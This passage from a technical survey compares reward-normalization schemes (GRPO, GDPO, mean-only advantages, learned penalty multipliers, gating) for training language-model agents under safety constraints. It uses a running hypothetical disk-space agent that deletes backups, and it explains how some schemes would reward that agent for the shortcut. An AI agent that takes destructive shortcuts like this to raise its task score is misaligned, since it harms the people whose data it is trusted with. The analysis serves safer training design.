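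Separate normalization also didn't make training stable by itself. Both runs in the ablation used KL-Cov, an extra penalty on the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of variety in the model's output. A separately normalized run without KL-Cov fell from 56.6% on GSM8K at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260. Joarder and colleagues note that each training curve comes from a single run.

In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a similar ablation for diffusion language models, which can produce several tokens at once. They rewarded correct answers and the number of tokens produced per step. They also measured a collapse ratio, the share of pairs within a group whose advantages differ by less than a small threshold. Separate normalization lowered this ratio substantially on GSM8K.

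A lower collapse ratio, like GDPO's larger number of distinct advantages, is weak evidence by itself that separate normalization produces better models. The training curves are more informative. When Hu and colleagues removed separate normalization, the total reward rose more slowly, fluctuated more and reached a lower peak. They plot the difference but don't report its size.

### Four failed runs with a search agent

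Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs that went wrong, reports the opposite experience. The model was a search agent with 4 billion parameters that could make several searches before answering. Its reward had five components, or channels: the overlap of its answer with the correct one, how well the answer was grounded in what it had found, and penalties for cost, redundant searches and certain actions. Verma standardized each channel within the group and tried four variants:

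- G1 used the five original channels and failed.
- G2 used channels based on search strategy and was unstable or crashed.
- G3 paid for strategy only under certain conditions. It ran out of memory near step 213 without having learned anything.
- G4 limited how much the extra channels could contribute. It had learned nothing after about 250 steps.

Verma calls this method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization and distinguishes it from the GDPO of Liu and colleagues, although both standardize each reward within the group. He attributes the failures to correlation between the channels. An agent that searches thoroughly tends to find better answers but also incurs larger penalties, so the standardized rewards and penalties offset each other.

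The correlation formula for equally weighted components shows how damaging this could be. Suppose answer quality, grounding, cost, redundancy and the number of penalized actions all tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two. If training rewards the first two and penalizes the other three, with equal weights on the standardized values, the correlation between answer quality and the advantage is proportional to 1 + 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0. The three penalized quantities each have a correlation of −0.58 with the advantage. Training would then push the agent to search less, with no net push toward better answers. Verma doesn't report the correlations or weights, so this is only an illustration, but it fits his diagnosis that the penalties diluted the signal for correct answers.

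The logs can't establish that separate normalization caused the failures. The successful baseline differed from G1 in at least three ways. It added the components into a single score, made the behavioral rewards depend on a correct answer, and used Clip-Cov, a method related to KL-Cov. Running out of memory is an engineering failure, and the log gives no best score for G1 or G2. One author's experience with one agent is a reason to test for dilution before relying on the method, but it doesn't outweigh the ablation by Joarder and colleagues, which changed only one step.

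Still, Verma's study is the only one of these that trains a language model to take several tool-using steps per attempt. Verma also found that the number of steps per attempt became erratic about fifteen training steps before the reward fell, which is a practical warning sign.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

None of the language-model experiments penalizes safety violations. They mostly reward format, length, readability or speed, and they use models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Length and format are easier to learn than safe behavior in an unfamiliar environment. In the mathematics runs with the smallest model, both methods nearly maximized the length reward within about 100 steps.

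Using the same penalty weight for both methods causes a more basic problem, because the weight applies to each violation under joint normalization but to each standard deviation of violations under separate normalization. In a group like A, with four successes and one violation in eight rollouts, a violation offsets 51% more task success under separate normalization than under joint normalization. An experiment that finds fewer violations with separate normalization may therefore have measured only the effect of a stricter penalty.

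Suppose that at λ = 1, joint normalization trains a disk-space agent with a 70% success rate and a 6% violation rate, while separate normalization trains one with 66% and 3%. Neither agent is better on both measures, so the developer has to train with several values of λ under each method and plot success against violations. If joint normalization with a larger λ also reaches 3% violations but keeps a 68% success rate, it is the better method at that violation rate. If its success rate drops to 60%, separate normalization is better there.

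The results in which both measures improved, such as GDPO's on tool calling, are harder to attribute to the weights. But a different weight might also have improved both measures under GRPO, for instance if the format reward was too weak for the model to learn the format reliably. These studies compare the methods at a single setting, except for a sweep over four length weights by Liu and colleagues.

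A test with rare violations would also need many evaluation rollouts. To distinguish a 1% violation rate from a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer needs about 2,300 rollouts from each model. This number accounts only for sampling error when evaluating two finished models. Training runs with different random seeds can also end at different violation rates, so each point on the curve would need several runs.

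## What changes when the penalty weight is learned during training?

To compare fixed penalty weights, a developer has to train a model with each one and measure how often it breaks the rules. With a learned weight, the developer sets an acceptable violation rate first, and training adjusts the weight to reach that rate. This partly solves the problem with units. A weight of 0.5 may be stricter under one normalization than under another, but if it pushes violations below the limit, training lowers it.

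### The multiplier loop

Suppose the developer of the disk-space agent accepts violations in at most 1% of rollouts. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The agent produces a batch of rollouts, for example 64 groups of eight.
2. The checker counts the violations. If 20 of the 512 rollouts delete backups, the measured rate is 3.9%.
3. Training updates the model, using the current multiplier λ as the penalty weight.
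4. Training adjusts the multiplier by the distance between the measured rate q̂ and the limit d, times a step size β:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(q̂ − d))

With β = 1, the 20 violations raise λ from 0.5 to 0.529. Two violations would have lowered it to 0.494. λ settles when the measured violation rate averages the 1% limit, or falls to zero if the agent stays below that limit without a penalty.

Girgis and colleagues use a variant of step 4. They give the reward and each rule an adjustable number, and a softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. A single rule can take nearly all the weight, but no weight reaches zero. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), a paper on motion planning, describes a side effect of softmax weights. A rule gains weight only if its violation exceeds the weighted average violation. If two rules have equal weight and the agent exceeds one limit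 by 10 percentage points and the other by 2, the average is 6, so the second rule loses weight although the agent still breaks it too often. This happens with either kind of normalization.

### What a higher multiplier does to the update

The loop assumes that raising a rule's multiplier makes training push harder against violations of that rule. Girgis and colleagues ask whether this holds under GRPO. For one group, let N_R be the direction that makes successful rollouts more likely, and N_k the direction that makes violations of rule k more likely. Under joint normalization, the group's update is

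g = (λ_R N_R − Σ λ_k N_k) / σ_S

where λ_R is the weight of the reward. The multiplier λ_k appears in the numerator and also inside σ_S. Their Theorem 4.1 gives the effect of a small increase in λ_k on a fixed group of rollouts. Slightly rearranged, it is

∂g/∂λ_k = −N_k / σ_S + g × Cov(S, C_k) / σ_S²

The first term is the intended effect, a stronger push against violations of rule k. The second comes from the divisor, σ_S, and rescales the whole existing update, including the reward and every other rule. A higher penalty shrinks the update if violators score below the group's average, because it spreads the scores further apart and raises σ_S. If violators score above average, a higher penalty pulls their scores toward the rest, which lowers σ_S and makes the update larger.

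The full theorem also takes the softmax into account. If z_k is the adjustable number behind λ_k, then

∂g/∂z_k = λ_k × (∂g/∂λ_k − Σ_j λ_j ∂g/∂λ_j)

The sum runs over the reward and all the rules, and accounts for the weight that they lose when rule k gains some. Girgis and colleagues count this as a second form of coupling, on top of the shared divisor. Under joint normalization, however, the sum is always zero, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change GRPO's advantages. That leaves

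joint: ∂g/∂z_k = −λ_k N_k / σ_S + [λ_k Cov(S, C_k) / σ_S²] × g

separate: ∂g/∂z_k = −λ_k N_k / σ_Ck − λ_k × g

where σ_Ck is the standard deviation of rule k's cost. The second line is their Corollary 4.2, rearranged in the same way. Both lines consist of a push against rule k and a rescaling of the existing update. Separate normalization rescales the update by the same factor, −λ_k, in every group. Under joint normalization, the factor in square brackets depends on the group.

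The next table gives this factor for the three servers, with weights of 2/3 for the reward and 1/3 for the cost (λ = 0.5). The rollout that deletes backups is one of four successes in group A, one of eight in group B and the only success in group C.

| Rescaling factor | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint normalization | +0.02 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Separate normalization | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

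In groups B and C, the rescaling under joint normalization exactly cancels the push against violations, so λ had no effect on group B's update and changed group C's only by reversing it when λ exceeded 1. Under separate normalization, the loop can adjust both updates gradually.

In a mixed group like A, changing λ affects both methods. Under joint normalization, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increases the penalty for a violation from 1.08 to 3.02 and lowers the credit for a success from 2.16 to 1.51. Raising λ further to 10 barely increases the penalty, to 3.17, but cuts the credit to 0.32. With separate normalization and weights that sum to 1, the penalty at the same three values of λ is 1.01, 2.02 and 2.75, and the credit is 1.33, 0.67 and 0.18.

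Girgis and colleagues write that the shared divisor changes the relative contributions of the reward and the other rules. As with a fixed weight, this happens only when training sums over the groups in a batch. A higher multiplier then shrinks these contributions in some groups, increases them in others and doesn't change them in groups without violations.

### The limit applies to the average

Training with separate normalization no longer optimizes the original objective, as Girgis and colleagues concede, and a learned multiplier only partly fixes this. Because the multiplier is a single number, it can correct a penalty that is too strict or too lenient overall, but not one that is too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others.

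Suppose the multiplier settles at 0.8 under separate normalization. The exchange rate per event is then 1.51 × 0.8 = 1.21 successes for one violation on servers like group A, and 0.80 on servers where one rollout in eight succeeds and one violates. If a shortcut on the first kind of server gains 1.1 successes per violation, training discourages it because 1.1 is less than 1.21. If a shortcut on the second kind gains 0.9, training encourages it because 0.9 is more than 0.80. An agent that took only the first shortcut would free more disk space with the same number of violations, so it would score higher under the original objective, which has one exchange rate for all servers.

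Joint normalization would treat these two shortcuts consistently, but it still distorts the rate for habits that lead to success on one kind of server and violations on another.

### Lava and batteries

Girgis and colleagues first tested the loop on their grid with lava and a battery, with a limit of 1% for each rule. The grid is 10 by 10 tiles, a fifth of them lava, and the agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal. Its battery loses 5% per step, and a charge below 10% counts as a violation. Each run had 512,000 episodes in groups of eight, and each method used five random seeds.

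Under separate normalization, the violation rates rose toward the limits, and the multipliers adjusted to allow it. Under joint normalization, both rates fell close to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers remained small. Results also varied more between seeds. Around step 150,000, the goal and the lava rule swapped order in effective weight per standard deviation.

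Few developers would mind an agent that violates a rule less often than they allow, unless it also does its job worse. In both variants of the experiment, one with only the lava limit and one with a looser battery limit of 10%, joint normalization made training less stable and lowered final performance. In the second variant, the agent often failed to reach the goal.

Girgis and colleagues also trained agents with fixed weights. They tried nine lava weights from 0 to 1, each with a battery weight of 0 or 0.1, and tested every agent on 1,000 episodes. Under joint normalization, a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to keep lava visits near their minimum, so larger weights changed little. Under separate normalization, lava visits declined gradually as the weight rose, and the agents reached the goal more often.

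In this sweep, adding a battery penalty didn't change the lava rate under joint normalization. Under separate normalization, agents visited lava more often once the battery penalty was active, for lava weights up to 0.5. This doesn't fit the argument about coupling. If the shared divisor ties the rules together, the battery penalty should change the lava rate under joint normalization.

### Driving

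The second experiment uses NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters plans the next four seconds of driving. Its task reward is a weighted average of progress along the route, comfort, lane keeping and time to collision. Three rules forbid at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction, and the model must obey each rule in 99% of cases. Girgis and colleagues used groups of 16 and started from a model already trained to imitate human drivers.

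The benchmark's overall score multiplies the rule scores by the weighted average, so any violation sets that scene's score to zero. Stage 1 has 450 real scenes, and stage 2 has 5,462 synthetic ones in which the car starts from a bad position. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a learned penalty multiplier.

| Method | Score, stage 1 | Score, stage 2 | Stays on drivable area, stage 1 | Progress, stage 1 |
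|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Equal fixed weights, joint | 0.445 | 0.347 | 0.625 | 0.968 |
| Equal fixed weights, separate | 0.490 | 0.370 | 0.661 | 0.954 |
| Tuned fixed weights, joint | 0.463 | 0.350 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Tuned fixed weights, separate | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
| Overall score as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| Learned multipliers, joint | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
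| Learned multipliers, separate | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.796 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.891 | 0.721 |

Learning the multipliers made a much larger difference than the order of normalization. Under joint normalization, learned multipliers raised the stage 1 score to 0.743, from 0.463 with tuned weights. Separate normalization then added 0.031 in stage 1 and 0.080 in stage 2. Stage 1 has only 450 scenes, so its gain could be largely sampling error, but the stage 2 gain is too large for that. The table doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

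All four models trained with fixed weights scored below the starting model in both stages. They made faster progress but left the drivable area more often. This happened even with the tuned weights, which put 0.8 on the drivable-area rule and only 0.05 on the task reward. Under joint normalization, switching from equal to tuned weights had little effect. Progress went from 0.968 to 0.967, and compliance with the drivable-area rule went from 0.625 to 0.643. Under separate normalization, the same switch raised compliance from 0.661 to 0.765.

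Training directly on the overall score acts as a hard gate, because any violation reduces the reward for the scene to zero. The resulting model scored 0.612 and 0.381 in the two stages, worse than the starting model in each. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication, which removes the learning signal whenever a rollout breaks any rule. GRPO's normalization can't be the only cause, because PPO with the same reward also did badly, at 0.589 and 0.415. The gated GRPO model still beat three of the four fixed-weight models in each stage.

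PPO-Lagrangian did worse than separate normalization in stage 1 and better in stage 2. It had fewer collisions in both stages but made less progress. It also needs a value model with another 3 billion parameters. These results don't show that either method is better overall.

With learned multipliers and joint normalization, the drivable-area rule ended up with nearly all the weight and the task reward with almost none. Compliance still stayed below 99% throughout training, while progress kept rising and later declined only slowly. Under separate normalization, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell as its weight fell. At around 2,500 steps, collisions became more frequent, and the multiplier updates moved weight from the drivable-area rule to the collision rule.

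### Short answers to math problems

In the third experiment, Girgis and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. The main reward was for short answers, and the constraints were correctness, the right format and a valid integer. They required 99% compliance for the format and integer constraints. For correctness, they set thresholds of 75%, 90% and 95% for the three model sizes, because a threshold that a model can't reach could stall training. The table shows the share of correct test answers and the average length in tokens.

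| Model size | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Learned multipliers, joint | Learned multipliers, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4% / 347 | 62.9% / 297 | 64.0% / 247 | 71.2% / 293 |
| 3 billion | 64.2% / 753 | 77.0% / 330 | 75.1% / 335 | 80.2% / 350 |
| 7 billion | 89.1% / 328 | 76.8% / 127 | 73.1% / 120 | 88.7% / 257 |

Separate normalization gave more correct answers than joint normalization at every model size, by 5 to 16 percentage points. At 7 billion parameters, PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.4 points higher than separate normalization, too small a difference to rank the two, and its answers were longer. With GDPO's fixed weights, the largest model gave very short answers and scored about 12 points lower on correctness than with the learned multipliers, so separate normalization alone wasn't enough to maintain correctness.

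None of the models reached its correctness threshold on the test problems. Girgis and colleagues say that all of them reached it on the training problems, and describe the difference as a small shift. With separate normalization, the models fell 4 to 10 points short. With joint normalization at 7 billion parameters, the shortfall was 22 points, which is hard to explain by a small shift.

### Why the distortion changes direction

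Joint normalization enforced the limits too strictly on the grid and too weakly in driving and probably in mathematics, so a developer can't correct for it by always setting the limit higher or always setting it lower. If the effective weight of a component (its weight times its standard deviation, divided by σ_S) is the right description, it should explain both outcomes.

Girgis and colleagues explain the driving result by differences in scale, which favor high-variance components. In groups where some rollouts leave the drivable area and others don't, the numbers don't support this. With one violator among 16 rollouts, the cost has a standard deviation of 0.242, the smallest possible value above zero. The task reward lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. With the tuned weights, the effective weight of the reward is then at most

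(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.242) = 0.13

times that of the rule. In such groups the rule should dominate.

The formula does explain the result in groups where every rollout obeys the rules or every rollout breaks the same ones. The costs are then equal and cancel, so σ_S is the reward's weight times its standard deviation, and the reward's effective weight is exactly 1 whether its nominal weight is 0.25 or 0.001. Progress and comfort almost always differ a little between rollouts, so these groups push the model toward progress at full strength. Such groups may be common. If the model stays on the road in 98% of its attempts at a scene, 72% of the groups of 16 contain no violation of that rule. Normalizing the reward and costs separately would multiply the push toward progress by the reward's small weight.

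On the grid, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so all eight rollouts often get the same reward, because they all fail early in training and all succeed later. If only lava visits differ, the penalty acts at full strength, as in group B. The loop keeps lowering the multiplier, but this doesn't switch the penalty off because a softmax weight never reaches zero. This also explains why adding a battery penalty didn't change the lava rate, as long as only lava visits differed in enough groups.

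The mathematics results fit the same pattern. A capable model often gets all its answers to a problem right, but the answers nearly always differ in length, so training then rewards brevity at full strength. Under joint normalization, the 7-billion-parameter model used 120 tokens per answer instead of 257.

So the formula can account for the direction in all three experiments, through groups where only one component varies. Girgis and colleagues don't report how common such groups were, so this remains an inference. It also doesn't explain why, under joint normalization, learned multipliers scored 0.743 and the tuned fixed weights scored 0.463. If the reward's weight doesn't matter in these groups, the learned multipliers should have done no better. One possible reason is the small constant ε in the divisor. Once the reward's weight is so small that its contribution to σ_S is comparable to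 ε, the division no longer restores the reward to full strength.

For the disk-space agent, the direction would depend on how the developer scores the task. With a 0/1 reward for freeing 20 GB, all the rollouts in many groups would earn the same reward, and joint normalization would tend to enforce the backup rule too strictly. If the reward were the number of gigabytes freed, it would vary between rollouts in almost every group. The agent would then get a full-strength push to free more space in any group where none or all of the rollouts touched the backups.

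### A robot arm and a hybrid car

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies separate normalization with a learned multiplier to a robot arm that must move objects without hitting obstacles. The arm practices inside a video model that predicts what its camera would see, so mistakes during training cause no damage. Training aims to keep the average predicted probability of contact over a rollout's 16 riskiest moments at or below 0.2.

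On the obstacle layouts used for training, the arm completed 53.3% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA, the best competing method. On other layouts, the rates were nearly equal (49.6% and 49.5%). SafeVLA doesn't train inside a video model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier or the normalization. None of the ablations combines reward and cost before normalizing.

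The ablations test the multiplier on a single task. When it started at 0.3 and was adjusted during training, the agent completed 48% of attempts safely. With the multiplier frozen, this fell only to 46%, and overall task success was higher, at 68% instead of 60%. The starting value mattered much more. The safe success rate was 38% with a start at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. The adjustments were too small to correct a bad start. With a step size of 0.05 and a cost limit of 0.2, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per update, even with no predicted risk, and training lasted 20 to 100 updates. A run that starts at 0.6 is still at 0.4 or higher after 20 updates. In the chosen model, the predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, so the multiplier was still falling.

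*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) trains a controller for a hybrid car that must end a trip of 3,605 time steps with its battery between 54.8% and 55.2% full. The method uses joint normalization, despite the paper's title. It subtracts the penalties from the reward, then standardizes the remaining return at each time step across 48 rollouts. The adaptive part is a minimum for the divisor, which grows with the size of the returns, unlike the minimum in *Qwen-Planner-Agent*. The method then adds a bonus for rollouts that meet the battery target and subtracts a penalty for those that miss it. Because both are applied after the division, the other scores in the group can't dilute them.

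With Rownak and colleagues' method, 75.4% of trips in the last fifth of training ended within the battery range, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian. They don't compare their method with separate normalization, so the result doesn't show which order is better. The controller never sustained its 99% target, and the multiplier stayed near its upper bound of 350 for most of training, so in practice it was close to a fixed weight.

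Changing that value had a large effect. With a single seed, the share of successful trips was 39.8% at 100, 79.7% at 350 and 49.2% at 1,000. Rownak and colleagues attribute the drop at 1,000 to the large final penalty, which they believe makes the updates too variable. But they also prove that the standardized returns have a variance of at most 1 at every time step, whatever the penalty, so the cause is unclear.

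### A learned price without the division

The loop doesn't require dividing by the standard deviation. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, train tool-using agents to finish tasks within a stated budget of tokens, tool calls or steps, and count exceeding it as the violation. They use mean-only advantages because dividing by the standard deviation changes the direction of the update that the loop is supposed to follow. Without that division, the average update is the intended one scaled by a constant factor of 1 − 1/G. In any group where some rollouts exceed the budget and others don't, the penalty for exceeding it is then exactly the current multiplier.

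They also keep a separate multiplier for each budget used in training. With a single limit on the average, an agent could regularly exceed tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. A developer could do the same for the disk-space agent, with one multiplier for each kind of server, so that good behavior on easy servers doesn't offset deleted backups on hard ones.

A learned penalty weight performed poorly on its own in Lamb and colleagues' experiments. They compared ten ways of scoring budget use, each with a single seed, and measured how far each fell short of the best method in tasks solved within budget. The reward with only a learned penalty weight was 7.5 percentage points behind on average, the third-worst result. Adding a fixed penalty that grows with overspending reduced the gap to 2.9 points, the best result. A simple rule that rewards only successes within budget, with no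 learned weight, was 3.3 points behind.

One reason may be that early in training, every rollout in a group can exceed a tight budget, so the penalty with the learned weight cancels out. The additional penalty still distinguishes a small overrun from a large one. For the disk-space agent, it would count how many archives a rollout deletes instead of recording only whether it deleted any.

Lamb and colleagues also cap the learned penalty weight at 1, the reward for a success, so that a success that exceeds the budget never scores below a failure that stays within it. The cap keeps the agent attempting the task, but it may prevent the loop from raising the weight enough to enforce the budget, and they don't claim that the loop enforces it.

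## Can the exchange rate be held steady without separate normalization?

The exchange rate varies between tasks under joint normalization, and with the rarity of violations under separate normalization, because both methods divide by a standard deviation that differs from group to group. A developer who wants one violation to offset half a success on every task can skip the division, as Lamb and colleagues did for their budget-limited agents, and use the combined score minus the group mean as the advantage.

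In group A half the rollouts succeeded, one of them by deleting backups. In group B all eight succeeded and one deleted backups, and in group C the only success came from deleting them. At λ = 0.5 the mean-only advantages are:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +0.56 | +0.06 | (none) |
| Violating success | +0.06 | −0.44 | +0.44 |
| Failure | −0.44 | (none) | −0.06 |
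| Violating success without a penalty | +0.50 | 0 | +0.88 |

A success adds 1 to the score in every group and a violation subtracts 0.5. The penalty lowers the violator's advantage by 0.44 in each group, slightly less than 0.5 because the violator's own score is part of the mean. The exchange rate is also the same across tasks. In the earlier batch of one group like A and one like B, a habit of deleting archives had to raise the success rate by 19 points to break even under joint normalization and by 15 under separate normalization. With mean-only advantages, it has to raise the rate by 10 points, the same as under the plain scores.

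REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each rollout with the average of the other rollouts in its group. Bay and Yearick prove that this gives the mean-only advantages multiplied by G/(G − 1), a constant that can be offset by adjusting the learning rate. With eight rollouts the factor is 8/7, so the violating rollout in group C gets an advantage of +0.50.

Training at λ = 0.5 still encourages the agent to delete backups in group C, as it does with separate normalization. Mean-only advantages apply the chosen exchange rate even if it was a poor choice.

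Dr. GRPO (Liu, Chen and colleagues) uses this advantage. According to the GDPO paper (Liu and colleagues), so does DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model whose training combines rewards for correct outcomes, length penalties and a reward for staying in one language.

### What the division was good for

Without the division, the size of an update depends on the scale of the rewards. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that for 0/1 rewards, omitting the division can shrink the advantages nearly threefold in groups of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. In group B the violator's advantage shrinks sixfold, from −2.65 to −0.44, because the scores there differ by only 0.5.

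A uniform change in scale is easy to correct with the learning rate, and the optimizer may do much of this by itself. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its gradients have been. If every advantage becomes three times smaller, the steps hardly change. (The KL penalty doesn't shrink with the advantages, though, so it gains influence relative to the reward.)

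Differences between tasks are harder to correct. By Bay and Yearick's identity, if the contrast between good and bad rollouts is the same, a group with one success in eight produces an update 66% as strong as an evenly split group's under GRPO. Without dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, the figure is only 44%. This is why the hardest prompts in their simulation improved more slowly without that division.

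Reward ranges also matter, because if one task gives 1 for success and another gives the number of gigabytes freed, the second will dominate training. In a short blog post, *GRPO's Main Flaw*, Cesista (2025) sees this dependence on scale as an advantage. In his example, seven rollouts earn rewards of −1, 0 and 1 in one iteration and −5, 0 and 5 in the next. GRPO gives the best rollouts +1.08 both times, although the larger rewards mean that the agent got many more things right. He reports that GRPO did slightly worse in environments with several tasks than methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, but he gives no figures. His argument works if a point of reward means the same thing everywhere, and the developer has to ensure this when designing the rewards.

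### A model that never learned the format

The best-known result against mean-only advantages is an ablation on tool calling by Liu and colleagues. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Average accuracy was 29.3%, close to ordinary GRPO's 30.2%, but the share of correctly formatted outputs was 0%, compared with 76.3% for GRPO and 80.7% for GDPO. They conclude that removing the division can make training with several rewards unstable.

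The learning rate is an unlikely explanation. Liu and colleagues kept the rate of 0.000001 from an existing GRPO recipe, and that rate could be wrong for advantages of a different size. But a rate that was too low should have slowed both rewards, whereas the correctness reward rose about as high as with GDPO and higher than with GRPO.

Reward scale explains more of the difference. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and the format reward is 0 or 1. Within a group, this 6-to-1 ratio of ranges is the same with or without dividing by the group's standard deviation, so the difference must come from how groups compare with one another. Suppose four rollouts earn equal correctness rewards and only one has the right format. That rollout's advantage is +1.73 under GRPO and +0.75 without the division. In another group, two rollouts earn 3 for correctness and two earn −3. Their advantages are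 ±1 under GRPO and ±3 without the division. Leaving out the division makes the format signal about seven times weaker relative to correctness. The change would be smaller for groups with a smaller spread in correctness.

Groups with a format signal were probably also rare. Before training, the model got the format right in 4.7% of its benchmark answers. At that rate, only 18% of groups of four would contain at least one correctly formatted answer. If the correctness updates happened to make the correct format even less likely, it could disappear from the samples, and training could no longer reinforce it.

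This account is an inference from the reward ranges. A direct test would multiply the format reward by six, or rescale correctness to run from 0 to 1, and train again without the division. Liu and colleagues don't report such a run, so their ablation shows that mean-only advantages can fail when the reward ranges are mismatched, but not that they fail when a developer has chosen the ranges deliberately. The disk-space agent would have the same problem if its task reward were gigabytes freed and its penalty weight stayed at 0.5, because the penalty for deleting the backups would then only offset the reward for freeing half a gigabyte.

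### Evidence from interactive agents

The strongest result in favor comes from Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*. They trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications that an agent operates by writing code. Their method, LOOP, uses leave-one-out advantages. With the same hyperparameters, they also trained a version that divides by the group's standard deviation:

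| AppWorld test set | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| Challenge | 45.7 | 39.8 |

The reward is the share of a task's unit tests that pass, and some of those tests check that the agent made no extraneous changes. This is close to the disk-space agent's situation, since unwanted side effects lower the same score that measures task success. The table doesn't separate the two kinds of test, so we can't tell whether the agent made fewer unwanted changes. The 9.4-point gap is large, but it comes from five evaluations of one trained model per method, so a second pair of training runs might give a different gap.

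*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which also uses AppWorld, offers an explanation. On hard tasks, most groups contain no success, so the outcome reward produces no update. When a single rollout succeeds, dividing by the group's standard deviation produces what the paper calls a "high-variance spike". In group C, that spike is the +2.65 for the rollout that deleted backups. With mean-only advantages, the same rollout gets +0.44.

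Several recent projects have also trained agents without the division. *Long-MDR* (2026) used leave-one-out advantages to train a research agent with 9 billion parameters and up to 50 turns of tool use. The agent ranked first on five of six benchmarks among agents of similar size. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) chose a modified version of the method for a search agent because its advantage estimate is unbiased. *NormGym* (2026), which trains models to follow social norms, used groups of four and a learning rate ten times that of Liu and colleagues. It trained only a small set of added parameters, and such training often tolerates higher rates. These projects show that the approach works in practice, but they don't compare it with GRPO under otherwise equal conditions.

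Controlled comparisons elsewhere give mixed results. Dr. GRPO did far worse than GRPO on the slippery-ground navigation task in *RAGEN-2*. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. With that bonus, dividing by the standard deviation changed the balance between answers that training settles into by up to 0.19, an amount that varied irregularly with group size. Models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the predicted values. The division can therefore change the outcome of training as well as its speed. On a benchmark of public opinion questions, the division made no clear difference with two answers per group and gave slightly worse results with four.

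### One divisor for the whole batch

A developer can keep the exchange rate constant and still control the size of the updates by dividing every mean-only advantage in a batch by the same number. The natural choice is the standard deviation of all those advantages. For a batch of groups A, B and C, it is 0.300 at λ = 0.5. In every group, a violation then lowers the advantage by 0.5 / 0.300 = 1.67 and a success raises it by 3.34, so the exchange rate stays at 0.5. The violators' advantages are +0.21 in A, −1.46 in B and +1.46 in C.

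The step is GDPO's batch normalization without the earlier within-group divisions that make GDPO's exchange rate drift. Liu and colleagues mention a related method, DLER, which trains models to shorten their reasoning and also normalizes rewards across the batch.

As in GDPO, λ cancels out when the agent solves every task in the batch. In the earlier example, where all 64 groups are solved and four of them contain one violator each, every violator also gets an advantage of −10.6 here.

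A running average would make such jumps smaller. Suppose training tracks a running variance of the advantages, with 99% of the weight on its previous value and 1% on the new batch. If the running divisor was 0.300 and the agent then produces that batch of 64 groups at λ = 0.5, the divisor barely moves and each violator gets an advantage of −1.47 instead of −10.6. If the agent keeps solving everything for hundreds of batches, the average falls and the penalty weight loses its effect again. Setting a minimum for the divisor, or fixing it after the first few batches, would prevent this. Adam's running measure of gradient size creates a similar drift even with mean-only advantages. In *NormGym*'s settings, that measure covers roughly the last thousand updates.

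None of the experiments so far compares a running divisor with a group-based one when the score includes a safety penalty. The argument for the running divisor is based on the arithmetic.

### Paying only for safe success

Gating takes a different approach and removes the penalty weight altogether. The agent earns the task reward only if it broke no rule, so the score is

S = R(1 − C)

A rollout scores 1 if it succeeds without a violation and 0 otherwise. A violation therefore removes the full reward for a successful rollout but doesn't change the reward for a failed one.

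The next table shows the violating success's advantage under gating and under a penalty of λ = 2, which is twice the whole task reward:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gating, GRPO | −0.77 | −2.65 | 0 |
| Gating, mean-only | −0.38 | −0.88 | 0 |
| λ = 2, GRPO | −1.89 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| λ = 2, mean-only | −1.25 | −1.75 | −0.88 |

Under gating, all eight rollouts in group C score 0, so the group produces no update. Training no longer encourages the agent to delete backups on the server where it has found no safe solution, but it doesn't discourage it. The larger penalty does discourage it, and also slightly reinforces the seven harmless failures.

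Gating does not penalize violations in failed rollouts. If four of eight attempts succeed cleanly and two of the four failures delete backups, all four failures get the same advantage. If all eight fail, the deletions have no effect on training. An agent could therefore keep deleting backups whenever a task is going badly, which is also when it may be most likely to try something drastic.

Gating can be less strict than a penalty because it never takes away more than the reward for one success. The hasty clean-up script from the first section raised the success rate by 50 percentage points and the violation rate by 5. Even if every extra violation cancels a success, the rate of clean successes rises by 45 points, so the script earns more reward under gating. Under a penalty, it earns less reward only if λ is above 10.

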